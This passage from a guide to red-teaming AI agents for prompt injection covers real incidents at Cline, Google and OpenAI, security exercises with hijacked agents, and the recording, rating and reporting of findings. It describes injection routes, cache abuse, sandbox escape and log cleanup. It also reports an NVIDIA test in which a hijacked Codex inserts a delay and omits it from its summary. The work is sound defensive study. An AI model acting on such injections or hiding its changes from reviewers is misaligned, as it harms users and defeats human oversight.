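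On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used Cline's token for npm, a public registry of software packages, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. It also installed another program, which was legitimate and did no damage. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The thief probably got the token through the agent, but the public evidence is incomplete. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but he couldn't tell how they got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used the same injection.

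Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using caches in jobs that handle release credentials. It has also replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to the source code and the job that produced it.

### Similar weaknesses at Google and OpenAI

Larger companies have made similar mistakes. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes an agent that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool. The agent could do little more than view, edit and comment on issues, but it also had access to several secret keys, and instructions injected into an issue could make it write them into the issue's public text. Daelman's colleagues at Aikido Security tested this on a private copy with dummy keys, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of their report. Restricting an agent's tools is not enough if it can read a secret and write somewhere public.

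In November 2026, Worty and Madder (2026) claimed in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* to have attacked an OpenAI agent that suggested labels for issues about Codex, the company's coding agent. They say they used an injection to run code in the agent's sandbox, escaped from the sandbox, read secrets from the machine's memory and used a cache to gain control over publishing the official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

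The researchers work for Depi, a company that sells protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to make the story dramatic. But they thank OpenAI for letting them publish it, and their attack route closely resembles the one at Cline. The attack also shows why a red team should test the sandbox separately from the agent inside it.

These routes led to tokens and release credentials, so they don't show that an injection can reach model weights. Caches are a recurring weakness. In spring 2026 attackers used a cache to steal a publishing token from TanStack, an open-source project, apparently without any prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), the attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices and some of the company's private code. A red team could start by listing every cache that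 a release job shares with a job an outsider can trigger.

### When an ordinary penetration test is enough

Some attacks on coding agents don't depend on how the model responds. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* describes one in which Codex passed the name of a code branch to the command line without checking it properly. A crafted branch name could run commands and expose GitHub tokens. A penetration tester with no knowledge of language models could have found this flaw, and OpenAI fixed it with conventional measures such as checking the input and limiting the tokens.

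*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by NVIDIA's AI red team that is harder to classify. In the test, a malicious package writes an instruction file that Codex trusts. Codex then adds a five-minute delay to the engineer's program and leaves the change out of its summary for the reviewer. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised package.

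OpenAI has a point, because the attacker's code is already running by then. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary may unknowingly approve a change, which weakens the control at step 5. An ordinary penetration test would probably miss this problem. Injection testing is worth the extra work wherever a model's response to text determines what happens next.

### Appendix 4 as a test plan

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and measures for achieving them. Under Measure 6.2, signatories that deviate from a listed measure must achieve the same objective in another way, so the red team should test whether the objective is met. The Code leaves the choice of exercises and evidence to the provider, so those below are suggestions.

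| Objective in Appendix 4 | Exercise | Evidence produced | Does injection testing add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2: account for every copy of the weights | Search all storage for copies missing from the register | List of unregistered copies | No |
| 4.2: prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Make a hijacked agent try to copy a dummy weight file | Time of the alert, and how much the agent copied | Yes |
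| 4.2: protect weights in transit, in storage and in use | Intercept a transfer and try to read a server's disk and memory | Test report and encryption settings | No |
| 4.2: prevent physical access | Try to enter a data centre | Record of each door and check | No |
| 4.3: allow only necessary access to the weights | Try to reach them from every internal agent | Access list, with the permissions removed | Yes |
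| 4.3: find flaws in the software that can access them | Review the code and run a penetration test | Flaws found and fixed | Only if a model controls the software |
| 4.3: make it harder to extract the weights | Use a hijacked agent to request large amounts of output | Point at which the limit took effect | Yes |
| 4.4: stop models from copying themselves out | Run hostile code in the agent's sandbox | Log of every attempted connection | Yes |
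| 4.4: prevent sabotage of training | Make a hijacked research agent add marked records to a test data set | Share of the records that the checks caught | Yes |
| 4.5: validate access controls and find gaps | Work through the planted issue from each step | Result for each control | Yes |
| 4.5: invite the public to test exposed services | Include agents that read public issues in the bug bounty | Valid reports and repair times | Yes |
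| 4.5: let outsiders report problems | Send a test report to the public address | Time until a person replies | No |
| 4.5: detect suspicious activity | Hijack an agent without warning the defenders | Time until a person notices | Yes |
| 4.5: respond in time | Ask the defenders to shut the agent out | Proof that its old credentials fail | Yes |

A test report takes little effort and is worth sending. Khan reported Cline's flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he disclosed it publicly on 9 February, removing the faulty workflows within 30 minutes.

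Other measures in the appendix, such as background checks, apply only to people. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a background check is a review of its permissions. The Code requires providers to check at least every six months who and what may access unreleased weights. That is not often enough for agents if engineers add tools every week, so each new tool should also trigger a check.

### The Security Goal and the benchmark attacker

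Under Measure 6.1, signatories state which attackers their security mitigations must withstand. This Security Goal has to cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatories expect. In setting it, they have to consider at least their models' current and expected capabilities.

The benchmark for outsiders is the Code's group of ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They start without access to the company, but Samwald and colleagues assume they already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks.

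A goal such as "protect our weights against sophisticated attackers" is too vague to test. A provider could instead write that ten skilled professional attackers with four months and €1 million must not be able to copy the weights of an unreleased model, even if one of the provider's own coding agents follows their instructions from the first day. Including internal agents in the goal would also help the provider answer questions from the AI Office. According to Nemko Digital, the Office's first requests for information covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model.

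A full-scale exercise with ten people working for four months takes 40 person-months, whereas four testers working 20 days each provide about four. The full-scale exercise would be expensive, but a large provider could pay a security firm €1 million for one every year or two, which comes to €25,000 per person-month.

Most exercises will have to be shorter, so the team needs head starts. Instead of trying hundreds of issues or buying a stolen password, as real attackers could, the red team can start with a working injection or an employee's login. For each head start, the team should record how long it thinks the benchmark attacker would need to get that far. The estimates will be rough, but writing them down lets the security department dispute them.

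The Code's definition dates from July 2025 and doesn't mention AI tools. Ten professionals can probably do more in four months with the models of late 2026 than they could in July 2025. The red team should therefore use the provider's most capable model, inside the isolated environment, to help plan and run attacks.

Some of what the benchmark attacker could do will remain untested:

- Testers can't lawfully use a network of hijacked computers, which a criminal group may already have.
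- A short exercise can't reproduce an attacker who alters one file and waits two months before using it.
- Nobody can ethically threaten an engineer to find out whether she would hand over her password.
- The provider may not have permission to attack the cloud company that stores its weights.
- A dummy weight file may have different permissions from the real one, so an engineer has to compare the settings.

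State attackers with far larger budgets are also outside the benchmark. A provider that expects such attackers must still include them in its Security Goal under Measure 6.1, and passing an exercise built around ten people and €1 million is weak evidence that it could stop them.

### Exercises with the security operations team

The security operations team watches the company's alerts and responds to break-ins. In a joint exercise with this team, the red team hijacks an internal agent that holds dummy credentials and lets it work through the later steps of the attack chain. The first exercise can be open, with attackers and defenders in the same room. In later exercises, only one senior defender should know in advance.

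Afterwards the two teams compare their records minute by minute to establish when the agent first did something outside its task, when an alert appeared, when a person read it and when the agent's access ended. Average times can hide a long delay at one step. If the alert appeared after one minute but nobody read it for six hours, better detection software won't help much.

A hijacked agent is hard to notice if it uses an engineer's account, because the logs then show the engineer opening repositories, which is part of her normal work. Each agent should have its own identity, so that defenders can see what it did and block it without locking out the engineer.

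Attackers can also erase the evidence quickly. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign that used stolen credentials, not prompt injection. The attacker pushed malicious code into tens of thousands of repositories, undid the change within a minute, and then deleted the job record and its logs. Often the only trace was a missing number in the job history. A joint exercise should include the same cleanup to test whether the company's logs reach separate storage before they are deleted.

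Outsiders were the first to notice the bad release at Cline. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged it at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. Cline took nearly eight hours to replace it.

Revoking the agent's permissions is easy to get wrong. When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the company believed it had finished. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. Six days after that reply, someone used the remaining token to publish the bad release.

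During an exercise, the red team should keep a copy of every credential it takes. After the defenders say they have finished, it should try each one, along with any new access it created. In the November campaign, the attacker changed settings in Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services so that access continued even after the victims replaced their passwords and tokens.

OpenAI's response to the TanStack attack shows how much work a real incident can involve. The company isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced credentials, restricted the release of new code and checked how people had used their accounts. It also had to replace the certificates that identify its apps as genuine, so Mac users had until 12 June to update before the old certificates stopped working. Defenders should decide before an incident who can order a certificate to be revoked, because revoking it immediately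 could lock out customers.

After an agent is hijacked, defenders also have to find the injected text and remove every copy, including any in the agent's memory. If the planted issue is still in the repository, the agent may read it again as soon as an engineer restarts it with new credentials. An instruction file like the one in NVIDIA's test could also hijack the next agent that opens the project.

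Little public evidence exists on how well such exercises work. The accounts from Cline and OpenAI concern real incidents and don't show whether practice would have shortened them. A provider will also have few results of its own for years. If its defenders catch the hijacked agent in all four exercises in a year, their true chance of missing one could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The provider will learn more from the delays and mistakes in each exercise than from the number it passed.

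## Recording, rating and closing findings

A test result is useful later only if the team has written down enough to repeat the test. Suppose a tester gets the email assistant to send out the salary list. An engineer then rewords the system prompt, the tester's message no longer works, and someone marks the ticket as fixed. The new prompt may have removed the weakness, or the message may have failed only this time, and a different wording might still get the list out.

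### A finding from discovery to closure

The team opens a record as soon as an attack works once, and fills in the rest as work on the finding continues. Here is a finished record for the salary attack. Every name, date and number in it is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PI-0147 |
| Model and system version | Model 4.2, build of 2 November 2026; assistant 9.1 |
| System prompt and tools | Prompt version 31; mailbox, file and mail tools; mail filter on |
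| Entry point | Hidden text in the body of an incoming message |
| Attacker's access | Knows the user's address; has no account |
| Goal | Send the salary list to an outside address |
| Full log | All 60 attempts, with messages, tool calls, filter scores and settings |
| Successes out of attempts | 9 of 60; 4 of the 6 wordings worked at least once |
| Harm | Any file the user can open could leave the company; severity Critical |
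| Affected products | Email assistant; calendar assistant not yet tested |
| Owner | Head of email products |
| Deadline | Limit the harm in 2 days; lasting fix in 30 |
| Fix | First, the user approves every outgoing message. Later, only messages to addresses she has not typed or approved |
| Retest | 0 of 300 attempts with 30 new wordings; 181 of 200 ordinary tasks completed, against 186 before |

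The record of each finding needs a separate field for the attacker's access, because testers often have advantages that an outsider lacks, such as a product with the filter switched off. Without that detail, a reader could wrongly assume that an outsider could get the same result.

The log should include failed attempts too. Microsoft warns in Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* that subtle differences in phrasing can change a model's behaviour and leave little trace. If the team keeps only the successful attempts, it can't compare them with near misses or check later whether the filter's scores were close to the limit.

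### Why ordinary vulnerability records fit badly

A conventional record describes a defect with a clear cause, steps to reproduce it, a list of affected versions and a supplier who can fix it. The security company Zafran says in its blog post *No CVE, No Problem* that AI failures often don't fit this pattern. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and the cause may lie in the model's weights, the documents it retrieves, its tools or its hosting setup.

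The salary attack worked in 15 per cent of attempts. An engineer who tries it three times has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the ticket as impossible to reproduce. The record should therefore state how many attempts the engineer needs to make before drawing a conclusion.

The attack's wording is a poor way to identify a finding because an attacker can reword it endlessly. The usual "fixed in version" field also works poorly when the fix is a retrained model. Retraining may make the weakness rarer without removing it, and it can change the model's behaviour in unrelated tasks. The weakness may also return in the next model, even if nobody has undone the fix.

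### Grouping wordings by cause

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international catalogue of publicly disclosed software flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws are probably separate if a developer can fix each one independently. This test also works for internal records.

Suppose the team has 40 messages that got the salary list out. It reruns all of them with one control changed at a time. Blocking mail to unapproved addresses stops 34. The other six hide the data in an image URL, and blocking external images stops those. The team therefore has two findings, one for the email route with 34 messages attached and one for the image route with six.

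All 40 messages also got past the filter. The CVE rules advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The team therefore wouldn't open 40 findings against the filter, but if a programming error stops the filter from reading attachments, that error is a separate finding.

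The underlying cause is that the model follows instructions in an email, but a single finding for that weakness would stay open for years and have no useful deadline. The team can instead keep a standing entry for the weakness and link each finding to it, so that the training department can see which of them its work might prevent.

If the team is unsure whether two problems are separate, it can start with one record and split it later. The CVE rules also recommend a single number in uncertain cases.

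Public labels make findings easier to compare across companies. CWE-1427 is the entry for prompt injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of software weakness. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with case studies. OWASP's list for agents includes "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation" and "Agentic AI Tool Misuse", and the salary attack fits both. The record should give the version of each list, because the lists change. CWE, for example, reached version 5.0 in October 2026 (CIRCL, *Common Weakness Enumeration*).

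### Three ways to rate severity

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows, and a calculator turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and anything above that is Critical.

Experienced raters can still disagree about how severe a vulnerability is. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's raters judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, but the database's raters disagreed on both points.

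The current version is CVSS 4.0. A rater could judge that the salary attack comes over the network, needs no account or user action, and exposes confidential data without altering anything. This gives a score of 8.7, or High. If the rater counts the request for a summary as passive user interaction, the score falls to 7.1.

Raters using CVSS 4.0 also answer a yes-or-no question about whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. They could answer yes because most attempts fail, but an attack that works 15 per cent of the time would then get the same score as one that works 0.1 per cent of the time.

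OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, is at version 0.8. It starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor total ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The email assistant could get 1 each for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. It could get 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, the difficulty of tracing its decisions and its memory. It gets 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, for a total of 5.

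The threat multiplier is 0.97 when a working demonstration exists. With no effective safeguards, the mitigation factor is 1:

(8.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97) × 1 = 9.3

That makes the finding Critical. If the rater counts the mail filter as a partial mitigation, the factor is 0.83 and the score drops to 7.7, which is High and below the original CVSS score. This result is odd because the attack got past the filter. OWASP's default is to assume weak mitigation unless the rater can show otherwise, and a red team should keep to it.

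Microsoft rates prompt injections by severity class instead of using a formula. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without any user interaction. If the same attack requires the user to click something, it is Important. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

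The table compares the salary attack with one of OWASP's own examples, in which an attacker gradually leads an assistant to give inaccurate answers.

| | Salary list leaves the company | Assistant gives inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 8.7, High | 2.1, Low |
| AIVSS, no effective mitigation | 9.3, Critical | 7.1, High |
| Microsoft's classes | Critical | Content issue |

OWASP and Microsoft agree on the theft unless the rater counts the filter as a mitigation. They disagree much more about the inaccurate answers. OWASP's 7.1 seems high for an assistant with no relevant tools, and it depends on maximum scores for memory and self-modification. But Microsoft's approach could remove a serious finding from the security queue. If an injected email puts a criminal's account number into a payment summary, the attacker has only influenced the output, yet the user may send the money.

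A provider could use Microsoft's classes for the first decision, because staff can apply them in minutes. It could add a class for false output that a user is likely to act on. It could then use the ten AIVSS factors to discuss which of the agent's powers to reduce. Neither scheme measures the attack success rate, so the provider should record that rate beside the severity. AIVSS even adds points for unpredictability when that unpredictability makes an attack fail most of the time. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its published table has no scale for this.

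Rating findings by CVSS alone could put many injections at the bottom of the list. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, prompt injection had an average CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57, which is Low. OWASP advises against averaging its own scores because a step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10, and the same caution applies to this average.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) rates whole attack paths against a medical assistant by reusing values from known flaws in other products. This saves time, but the reused values may not fit the product under test.

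### When a finding gets a CVE number

A CVE number lets people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, often the suppliers themselves, assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, an authorised organisation should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its remit and the flaw is public or soon will be. It should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires other people to act or assess their own risk. It cannot base its decision solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

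Customers clearly need to act when a flaw is in software they install. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools had a flaw that could let a crafted prompt bypass human approval and run code, and users had to upgrade, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. CIRCL records a CVE number for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab that could extract the contents of a private issue. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, also has a CVE number, although GCVE (2025) marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and customers had nothing to install.

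An injection that produces a silly summary shouldn't get a number, because it has no security impact. Neither should a flaw in an internal agent that was never available to the public. Authorities may not number a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless it is already public or someone else is expected to publish it.

Organisations treat system prompt extraction differently. Microsoft puts it outside the scope of its severity scheme. But according to CIRCL, a product called OpsTree REMS received a CVE number in November 2026 because logged-in users could make its chat assistant reveal its system prompt.

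It can also be unclear whether the number belongs to the model or to the product built on it. In October 2025 a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. Under the current rules, vulnerable products that rely on the same component each get their own number if there was a secure way to use it, and share one number if there was not. The developer of the email assistant could have restricted its mail tool, so the number for the salary flaw would probably belong to the assistant.

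Public records are a poor guide to how common prompt injection is. CIRCL lists only 29 CVE records under CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. EchoLeak may not be among them, because INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it under the older category of command injection.

### Choosing a fix

Restricting permissions is usually the quickest fix. Within a day or two, the email assistant's developer could require users to approve messages to new addresses. This adds clicks, and users may start approving messages without reading them.

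Changing the product's design, such as by having a model without tools read the mail, takes longer but can remove the route altogether. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such isolation makes systems more complex and limits how well an agent can combine information from different sources. The assistant might then struggle to answer a supplier's email using figures from an internal file.

A filter can be ready in days and may protect several products. However, it raises false alarms, slows responses and needs constant updating, and an attacker who adapts to it will probably get past it. It is best used as temporary protection while engineers build a better fix.

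Model training can help every product that uses the model, including those of customers the provider has never met. On its own, though, it is a weak response to a Critical finding, because it takes weeks or months and doesn't rule injection out. It also takes a lot of computing power, and the provider has to retest everything afterwards. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that training models to rank instructions has been tested mainly on models outside deployed agents.

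Developers can combine these fixes. Microsoft (2025) uses hardened system prompts, Spotlighting and detection tools together. For the salary attack, the developer could restrict the mail tool this week and send the attack to the training department for the next model.

OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent as well as patch the flaw when most of the AIVSS score comes from the agent's powers. Restriction may also be needed when those powers add little to the score. In the salary attack, restricting the mail tool is the obvious fix, even though the agent's powers add only 0.6 points. They add so little because the CVSS score already includes the theft they make possible.

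### Proving that a finding is closed

The team and the owner should agree on the closing test before the engineer starts work, and someone other than that engineer should run it.

To check a permission or design fix, a tester can first bypass the model and send forbidden tool calls straight to the software that should block them. If even one call gets through, the fix has failed, however well the model behaves. This test is quick and doesn't depend on finding the right wording for an injection prompt.

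In the second test, a tester who knows how the fix works writes new variants of the attack for the same route, and an automated attacker adds more. In the invented record, the team agreed to close the finding if none of 300 attempts with 30 new wordings extracted the file. Zero successes in such a test don't rule out a low success rate or an untried attack that would work.

The third test checks whether the assistant is still useful. It completed 186 of 200 ordinary tasks before the fix and 181 afterwards. If the agreed minimum was 178, the fix passes. Without a minimum, an engineer could close the finding by making the assistant refuse to send anything.

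The threshold for closing a finding may need to be different when the fix is retraining the model. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 15 to 0.5 per cent, that is a real improvement, but an attacker who sends many emails may still succeed. The team should therefore mark the finding as reduced and keep it open until another control blocks the route or someone accepts the remaining risk.

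If one of the finding's regression tests later succeeds, the team reopens the old record instead of creating a new one, so the history stays in one place.

### Accepting a risk

Some findings will stay open because a fix would cost too much or remove a feature customers need. In the salary case, the new restriction stops mail to strangers, but a colleague whose address the user has approved could still plant instructions in a shared document to have a file sent to them. Asking the user for approval every time would stop this, but the head of email products might decide that users won't tolerate it.

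A written acceptance should name that executive and state what could still happen, why the company isn't fixing it now and which safeguards remain. It also needs an expiry date, say 90 days away, because an acceptance without one tends to stay in force after the executive has left and the reasons for it no longer apply. When the acceptance expires, the finding becomes overdue again unless someone more senior signs an extension.

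Some changes should end the risk acceptance early. OWASP recommends a new assessment when a system gains tools, models, memory or outside connections, or when new attack patterns appear. If the assistant gains access to payroll records, an acceptance based on ordinary office files no longer makes sense.

The red team's lead can advise on the risk but should not accept it, because the lead doesn't control the budget for a fix. A product executive cannot use this process to accept a systemic risk either, because the Code requires a formal decision for that.

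### Looking after the attack library

The attack library holds the text of every successful attack, which a thief could use immediately. Most staff need only the record of each finding, which gives the route, the harm, the owner and the deadline. The company can restrict each attack's text to testers, the engineers working on that finding and the few people who prepare training data. It should log each time someone opens the text.

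The text of an injection should stay out of the ordinary ticket system. Many companies let AI agents read tickets, and an agent that opens a ticket containing a working injection might follow it. The ticket can instead contain the finding's identifier and a link to storage that no agent can reach.

Each entry needs a label showing whether the company may use it for training or must keep it for testing. The team should give all wordings with the same cause the same label on the day it opens the finding, so that close variants never end up in both sets. Attacks from outside evaluators need a further label showing whether the evaluators have allowed their use in training.

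Sharing attacks with other developers can prevent harm, because an attack on one model may work on another. A provider can start with developers whose products proved vulnerable in its own tests, and send them the cause and a few examples through a secure channel. There is no established venue yet for sharing attacks more widely. In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks proposed a framework for sharing AI vulnerabilities that includes a dedicated information-sharing centre, according to Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026).

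A well-kept library also saves work inside the company. OWASP says organisations that put off structured documentation often repeat costly searches for weaknesses they have already found. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for a team whose best testers may leave.

### Which measures to track

Time to fix is the most useful measure for management if it includes open findings. If a team closes eight findings in 10 days each and leaves two open for 200 days, the average for only the closed findings is still 10 days. The company should report the age of the oldest serious open finding alongside the average, and separate the time taken to limit the harm from the time taken to complete the lasting fix.

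The recurrence rate is the share of closed findings that later reopen. A high rate suggests that engineers are blocking particular wordings, or that new models are reintroducing old weaknesses. A rate of zero is reassuring only if the team still runs the regression tests.

Attacker effort per success is the time and number of attempts that testers need to find a new serious weakness. If the time rises from two days to nine for a similar team with the same access and tools, the product has probably become harder to attack. The comparison is invalid if the best tester has left or the team has acquired a better automated attacker.

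The raw count of findings is misleading because it depends on how the team groups them. The 40 messages that stole the salary list could count as 40 findings, two or one. The count also rises when the team starts testing another product. The wider software industry has the same problem. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August 2026. Its employee Madison Ficorilli believed this was an annual record for any authority but said "This is not a competition," according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026).

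## What is reported to the AI Office, customers and the public

The red team's record of the salary attack contains working attack text, the filter's scores and the name of the executive responsible for the fix. Nobody outside the company needs all of that. The AI Office needs enough detail to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable, while a company that builds on the model mostly needs to know which tools it can safely connect to the model.

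| Document | Reader | What the red team contributes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Test methods, criteria and results | Always up to date |
| Model Report | AI Office | Results, samples and the limits of each defence | By launch, then after material changes |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Logs and the cause of the attack | Within 2 to 15 days |
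| Customer documentation | Companies that build on the model | Weak entry points and recommended limits | Before they connect the model to their tools |
| Public summary or system card | Anyone | Success rates and how the team measured them | Usually at launch |

The provider should draw all five disclosures from the same records. If the public summary gives a success rate of 0.2 per cent and the Model Report gives 2 per cent, both may be correct because they are based on different numbers of tries, but the provider has to be able to explain the difference.

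### Technical documentation under Annex XI

Section 2 of *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the provider of a systemic-risk model must add to its technical documentation. The provider must describe in detail its evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. It must also describe in detail the measures it has put in place for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming, and adaptations to the model, such as fine-tuning.

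These providers can hardly omit the item on adversarial testing, even though it begins with "where applicable", because *Article 55* requires them to conduct and document such tests. The annex also covers how the testing works, so a spreadsheet of success rates wouldn't be enough. The provider should explain who attacks the model, what access they have and how a finding leads to a fix. The team's charter and threat model already contain most of this. If the provider trains the model on successful attacks, it should say so here and identify the attacks it held back for testing.

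### The Model Report

A signatory of the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must immediately supply an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

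Under Measure 7.3, the report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The provider explains how it ran and scored each test, and how the results compare across model versions and test settings. It also describes the access and resources that internal and outside testers had, so the AI Office can see whether they had 20 days or three. The salary attack would probably not have its own entry, but it would count towards a published success rate. The new restriction on the mail tool would appear among the safety mitigations.

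The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five is very few for an injection test, because if 2 per cent of attacks succeed, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all five samples will be failed attacks. Signatories must also supply any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk. The red team should therefore add its most damaging successes and label them as selected, not random. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample, which the provider can produce only if it kept the failed attempts.

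For each safety mitigation, the provider describes how it withstands attack and where it falls short. Samwald and colleagues give the example of training on bad behaviour, which can make later cases of that behaviour harder to identify. A red team has a similar problem when a model has learned the team's attacks. An honest entry for the email assistant's filter would give its false alarm rate and the number of tries an adaptive attacker needed to get past it.

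On the security side, the provider states its Security Goal, lists its security mitigations and explains how they meet the goal. If it replaced a measure listed in Appendix 4, it has to justify the replacement. The results of exercises belong here, such as how much of a dummy weight file a hijacked coding agent copied.

Measure 7.4 also requires providers to supply any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over publication, and the provider doesn't have to endorse what they wrote. A provider that used no outside evaluator must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail throughout, to the extent their size requires.

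### When the report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", and most new findings won't meet that test.

| Event | Does the Model Report need an update? |
|---|---|
| A tester finds another wording for hidden text in emails, and the success rate barely changes | No |
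| Researchers publish injections hidden in audio, which the provider never tested, and half of them work on its model | Probably, because the old evaluations no longer reflect real attacks |
| The provider adds a tool that makes payments | Probably, and before customers get the tool |
| One customer connects the model to its own calendar | Usually not, unless many customers do the same and the model's use changes materially |
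| Attackers hijack an agent built on a similar model and disrupt a hospital | Probably, because incidents involving similar models count |

When the provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For a newly discovered attack, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". The provider sends the AI Office the updated report, with a list of changes, within five business days of confirming it. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if, for example, the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will be on the market within a month.

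Measure 7.2 requires the provider to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it could write that the justification fails if any attack on an agent with a payment tool succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time within 15 tries. The red team would then know in advance which result to report upwards on the same day.

### Records for ten years, and a public summary

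Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them. These documents include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety mitigations and, as far as the provider knows, its integration into AI systems. Signatories must keep them for at least 10 years after the model reaches the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, but these records need not be in one place. A red team would contribute, among other things, the written reasons for releasing a model after a temporary hold.

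Software can change a lot in ten years, so the provider needs to store its test records in a format it can still open in 2036. It also needs to explain each result so that someone who never met the tester can understand it.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This condition gives providers a lot of discretion. They can also leave out details that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish system cards, which are long documents that describe a new model's tests and risks.

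### When an injection becomes a serious incident

A red team's successful attack in an isolated environment is a finding, because nobody was harmed. An attack on a deployed product may be a serious incident, which Article 55 requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the reporting deadlines according to the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to. The examples in the table are invented.

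| Harm | First report due within | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A hijacked maintenance agent destroys the pumps of a city's water system |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | A hijacked coding agent sends out the weights of an unreleased model |
| A person's death | 10 days | A hijacked hospital agent changes a drug order, and the patient dies |
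| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | A hijacked purchasing agent empties a small firm's bank account |

The period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code sets other deadlines in business days but these in days, so weekends probably count. If an incident fits two rows, the provider should meet the earlier deadline.

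The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of the model's role in the incident, the provider's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. If some of this is still unknown, the provider says so in the report.

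The Code's recitals note that logs are easy to lose before anyone realises they matter, and that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories keep the relevant information for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. For a model released in November 2026, the ten-year retention period for general documentation ends in November 2036, but the records of an incident in March 2034 must be kept until at least March 2039.

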